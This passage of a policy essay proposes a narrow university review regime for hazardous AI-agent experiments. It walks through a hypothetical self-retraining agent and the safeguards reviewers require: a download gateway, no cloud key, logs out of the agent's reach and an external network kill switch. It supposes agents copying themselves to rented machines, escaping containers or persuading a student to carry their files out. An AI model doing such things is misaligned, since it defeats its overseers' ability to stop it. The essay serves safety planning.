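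Reviewers would have to state which of the permitted matters each of their requests concerned. This would discourage the irrelevant comments that slow down IRB review. Morris and colleagues describe a proposal to a Yale IRB to use a new PET scanner in place of an old one. A reviewer added that replacing any MRI scanners would need another committee's approval, although nobody had proposed to replace one. The researcher must respond formally to each such comment, and the board must then evaluate the response.

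The most difficult restriction is that reviewers, unlike IRBs, couldn't consider the value of the research. With safeguards in place, every run would have to expose outsiders to no more risk than the automated traffic they deal with every day, however important the experiment. This is a drawback, because some tests of dangerous behavior may be worth a larger risk. But if reviewers could allow more risk for important research, they would have to decide which research is important.

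### Rules for the reviewers

Two named experts, such as a network security engineer and a computer scientist who builds agents, would review each project. They could tell whether a safeguard worked, and people are probably more careful about what they demand when they have to sign their names to it. But a junior engineer whose name is on the review may hesitate to refuse a famous professor. Borrowing one reviewer from another university would help.

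Reviewers who refused permission would have to give their reasons in writing and explain how to appeal. Article 76 of the EU AI Act already requires this of authorities that object to a real-world test. As in *Freedman*, the reviewers would bear the burden of proof. They would have to describe a specific way the run could harm an outsider.

Reviewers would also have a deadline. Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a plan to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions counts as approved if the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, unless national law doesn't allow approval by silence. Approval by silence is harder to justify when it would release an agent that can copy itself, so if the two reviewers took more than ten working days, the decision would pass to the head of research computing, who would have five more. If that person didn't answer either, the work could start on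 the terms in the researcher's plan. There is a small chance that a dangerous run would go ahead because three people were late. Without this default, however, reviewers could stop any project by ignoring it, without ever giving a reason.

Appeals could go to the faculty grievance committee, as the AAUP recommends for appeals of IRB decisions. The committee would need advice from an independent engineer, since most of its members couldn't judge a network safeguard. Researchers would not start the run until the committee had decided.

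Each year the university would publish the number of projects reviewed, changed and refused, and how long the decisions took. It would also publish what the audits found and any harm to outsiders from reviewed or unreviewed projects. The AAUP complained in 2013 that, after more than three decades of federal rules, nobody had reliable evidence of how well the IRB system was working. A new system could collect such evidence about its own work from the start.

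Finally, the rule would expire after three years unless the faculty voted to renew it. Review bodies can shrink without an expiry date, but the process may take a long time. NIH proposed in 1996 to end its committee's approval of individual gene-transfer experiments on patients, but did not end the committee's case-by-case review of them until 2019.

### An agent with two weeks of internet access

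Suppose a university group wants to know whether an AI agent can improve its own training. The group has downloaded an open-weight coding model, which anyone can run and modify. For two weeks, the agent will edit the code that trains it, train a new version, and keep the change if the new version does better. The new version then takes over as the agent. The group wants to give the agent internet access so it can read recent papers and download software.

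The experiment is invented, but it resembles autoresearch, a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built. VentureBeat explains that Karpathy's agent edits a training script, runs it for about five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the results improve. It completed 126 experiments in one night. Fortune (2026) reports that 20 of the changes also sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

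The group's lead researcher checks the project against the list of triggers. The agent can reach any website and retrains itself, so the project needs review. The agent also holds a key to the group's cloud account, which lets it rent extra processors when the university's are busy. The reviewers ask five questions.

| Question | The group's plan | Change requested |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent reach? | Any website | A gateway that allows downloads from a list of paper archives and software libraries, and blocks everything else |
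| Which accounts can it use? | The group's cloud account | No cloud key; a person rents any extra processors |
| Can it alter its own safeguards? | The logs and network settings are on the agent's machine | A separate machine for both, which the agent can't log in to |
| Who would notice a problem? | A student reads the logs every morning | An automatic stop if the agent keeps trying blocked addresses, and a named person on call |
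| How would the group stop it? | Log in and end the program | A switch that cuts the network from outside the machine, which the group tests beforehand |

The cloud key is the most dangerous part of the plan. The agent could use it to start a copy of itself on a rented machine, where the group's switch would have no effect. The morning check is also too slow. An agent working at the pace of Karpathy's could run more than a hundred experiments before the student read the logs.

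The reviewers also ask the group to save every version of the agent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, warn that a faulty or malicious change an agent makes to its own code can persist in later versions. With an archive like the one in the *Darwin Godel Machine*, the group could trace such a change to its origin.

The group accepts everything except the fixed list of websites, because the agent may need a site that nobody thought to include. The reviewers agree that a member of the group may add sites during the run, for downloads only. One reviewer also asks the group not to publish any improved training method, since companies could use it to build more powerful models sooner. The other points out that this hazard comes from the knowledge itself rather than from running the experiment, and they drop the request.

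On the sixth working day, the reviewers approve one two-week run with the model named in the plan. Switching to a stronger model would require another review, because the agent's earlier work might make that model more capable too. When Liu and colleagues used a stronger model with code that an agent had developed with a weaker one, the combination solved 96.9% of the Polyglot programming problems.

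The reviewers can't be certain that the gateway has no flaws, and a good coding agent might find one, so the switch has to work even if the gateway fails.

With these changes, the agent can still read new papers and rewrite its training code, so the group can answer its question. If the group had wanted to study how an agent behaves with money and accounts, the changes would have ruined the experiment. In that case, the reviewers could have suggested a prepaid account with a low limit at a cloud company that had agreed to the test. If no arrangement had met the standard, the reviewers would have had to refuse.

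### The same experiment without review

The group could avoid review by downloading the papers and software first, then running the agent on a machine with no outside connection. The agent would still retrain itself for two weeks, but the other triggers wouldn't apply, so the group could start that day.

Running the agent offline would prevent researchers from seeing what it did with papers that appeared during the run, but much of this research doesn't need the internet. Liu and colleagues let their agent rewrite its own code inside containers, which separate a program from the rest of a computer. The containers had no network access, and the agent could read the host computer's files but not change them. By changing only the code around a freely available model, they raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. They think any plan to give such an agent wider access should first go through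 an explicit safety review, which is close to what the triggers would require.

A container is weaker protection than a separate machine because it normally shares the host's operating system, and an agent that is good at finding software flaws might escape. The university could publish a list of setups that count as isolated, and remove containers from the list if agents began escaping from them.

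### Why scope matters

Some invented figures show why the choice of triggers matters. Suppose a university has 1,000 computing projects a year, and 10 of them are hazardous to outsiders. Reviewers catch 80% of the hazardous projects they see and wrongly hold up 10% of the harmless ones. The university can review every project, or only the 40 that meet its triggers, which include 8 of the 10 hazardous ones.

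| | Review all 1,000 | Review 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous projects reviewed | 10 | 8 |
| Hazardous projects caught | 8 | 6.4 |
| Hazardous projects missed | 2 | 3.6 |
| Harmless projects wrongly held | 99 | 3.2 |

Reviewing everything would catch 1.6 more hazardous projects and wrongly hold about 96 more harmless ones, or about 60 harmless projects for each extra hazardous one caught. Someone who thinks one missed project could be a disaster may find 60 delays acceptable, and these figures don't prove them wrong.

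The figures assume, however, that reviewers are as accurate with 1,000 projects as with 40. If they have 400 hours a year, they can spend ten hours on each of 40 projects but only 24 minutes on each of 1,000. If the rush lowered their catch rate from 80% to 64%, reviewing everything would catch 6.4 hazardous projects, the same number as narrow review, and the extra delays would achieve nothing. Seeing so many harmless projects could also make reviewers stricter over time, as happened with the Harvard students.

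The quality of the triggers matters even more. If the triggers selected only 4 of the 10 hazardous projects, reviewers would catch about 3, and the case for reviewing more projects would be much stronger. The university therefore needs the yearly audit of unreviewed projects, which is its best chance of finding out how many hazardous projects the triggers miss.

### Notification, advice and liability

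The university might not need to require approval if a milder rule worked as well. MIT's *NIH Guidelines Cheat Sheet March 2013* (2013) lists six categories of experiment under the NIH guidelines. Four require approval in advance, one requires only that researchers notify the biosafety committee when they start, and one is exempt.

Notification causes almost no delay, and it tells the university whom to call if a website complains. It works if someone has time to read the notice and step in before anything goes badly wrong, but an agent with a cloud key could do damage on the first night. Notification would make more sense when a group wanted to repeat an approved run with the same model and safeguards. The AI Act does something similar for real-world tests, which may last six months and be extended by up to six more if the company gives notice and explains why it needs the time.

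The AAUP suggests that researchers could consult an adviser on research risks. An adviser would be cheaper than a reviewer and could often answer within a day. That would help a researcher who didn't realize that their supposedly isolated agent could still download software, but it would do little about someone who was confident and wrong, as Morris was. A university should probably appoint an adviser anyway, because researchers who decide for themselves need someone to ask when they are unsure.

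AI systems could also do the reviewing. In *Ouroboros*, language models review the changes an agent makes to itself. They can run continuously and read every line, which a human reviewer can't. But *Ouroboros* acknowledges that they can share the agent's blind spots, so they would be more useful as extra monitors during an approved run than as replacements for the people who approve it.

Researchers should remain liable whatever reviewers decide, because approval that excused them from responsibility could make them less careful. As Morris and colleagues recount, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno worried in 2001 that scientists who left the protection of subjects to outside committees would feel less bound to police their own actions. A researcher whose approved agent damaged a stranger's computer should still be liable for any carelessness.

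### Whether a short list would work

Any list goes out of date. Fifty years after its first recombinant DNA guidelines, NIH has drafted a policy to modernize its biosafety rules. The draft would move the classification of dangerous organisms from the guidelines to supplementary materials, which are presumably easier to update. AI rules may go out of date much faster. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it two years later.

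Triggers based on access should last longer than triggers based on computing power, because even a much more capable program will usually need a connection to reach an outside machine. The limits on scale would need changing most often. In an emergency, the head of research computing could add a trigger that would lapse after six months unless the faculty voted to keep it.

The list of triggers would miss some hazards. It would have covered the Morris worm, but not the Linux patch study, in which people sent the flawed code by email. It would also miss an agent on an isolated machine that persuaded a student to carry its files out on a memory stick. The university could cover the Linux study by adding all experiments on outsiders who haven't agreed to take part. But that would also cover the fake complaints to restaurants and much harmless social science, and the rule would start to resemble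 the Common Rule. It seems better to leave such cases to the adviser and the misconduct rules, even though they will miss some.

People who fear a published method more than a test run will think reviewers are checking the wrong thing. The MIRI staff members who drafted the treaty on superintelligence would prohibit much of this research even on an isolated machine. If they are right about the danger, a university's reviewers couldn't remove it, because another laboratory could discover and publish the same method.

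Critics of IRBs have good reason to expect even a narrow review to grow. The University of Richmond's *NIH section III designations* classifies most work with the E. coli strain K-12 as exempt from the NIH guidelines, but still requires the biosafety committee's approval. Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* (2021) requires researchers to register exempt experiments. So review can spread to work the rule exempts, even when the rule covers physical hazards and experts apply it.

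An AI review could grow in the same way. A cautious administrator might ask every project that uses an agent to register. This would be harder because only the faculty could add permanent triggers, and the yearly figures would show whether the number of reviewed projects was rising. If the university told a researcher to submit a project that met no trigger, the researcher could challenge the demand before the grievance committee and keep working in the meantime.
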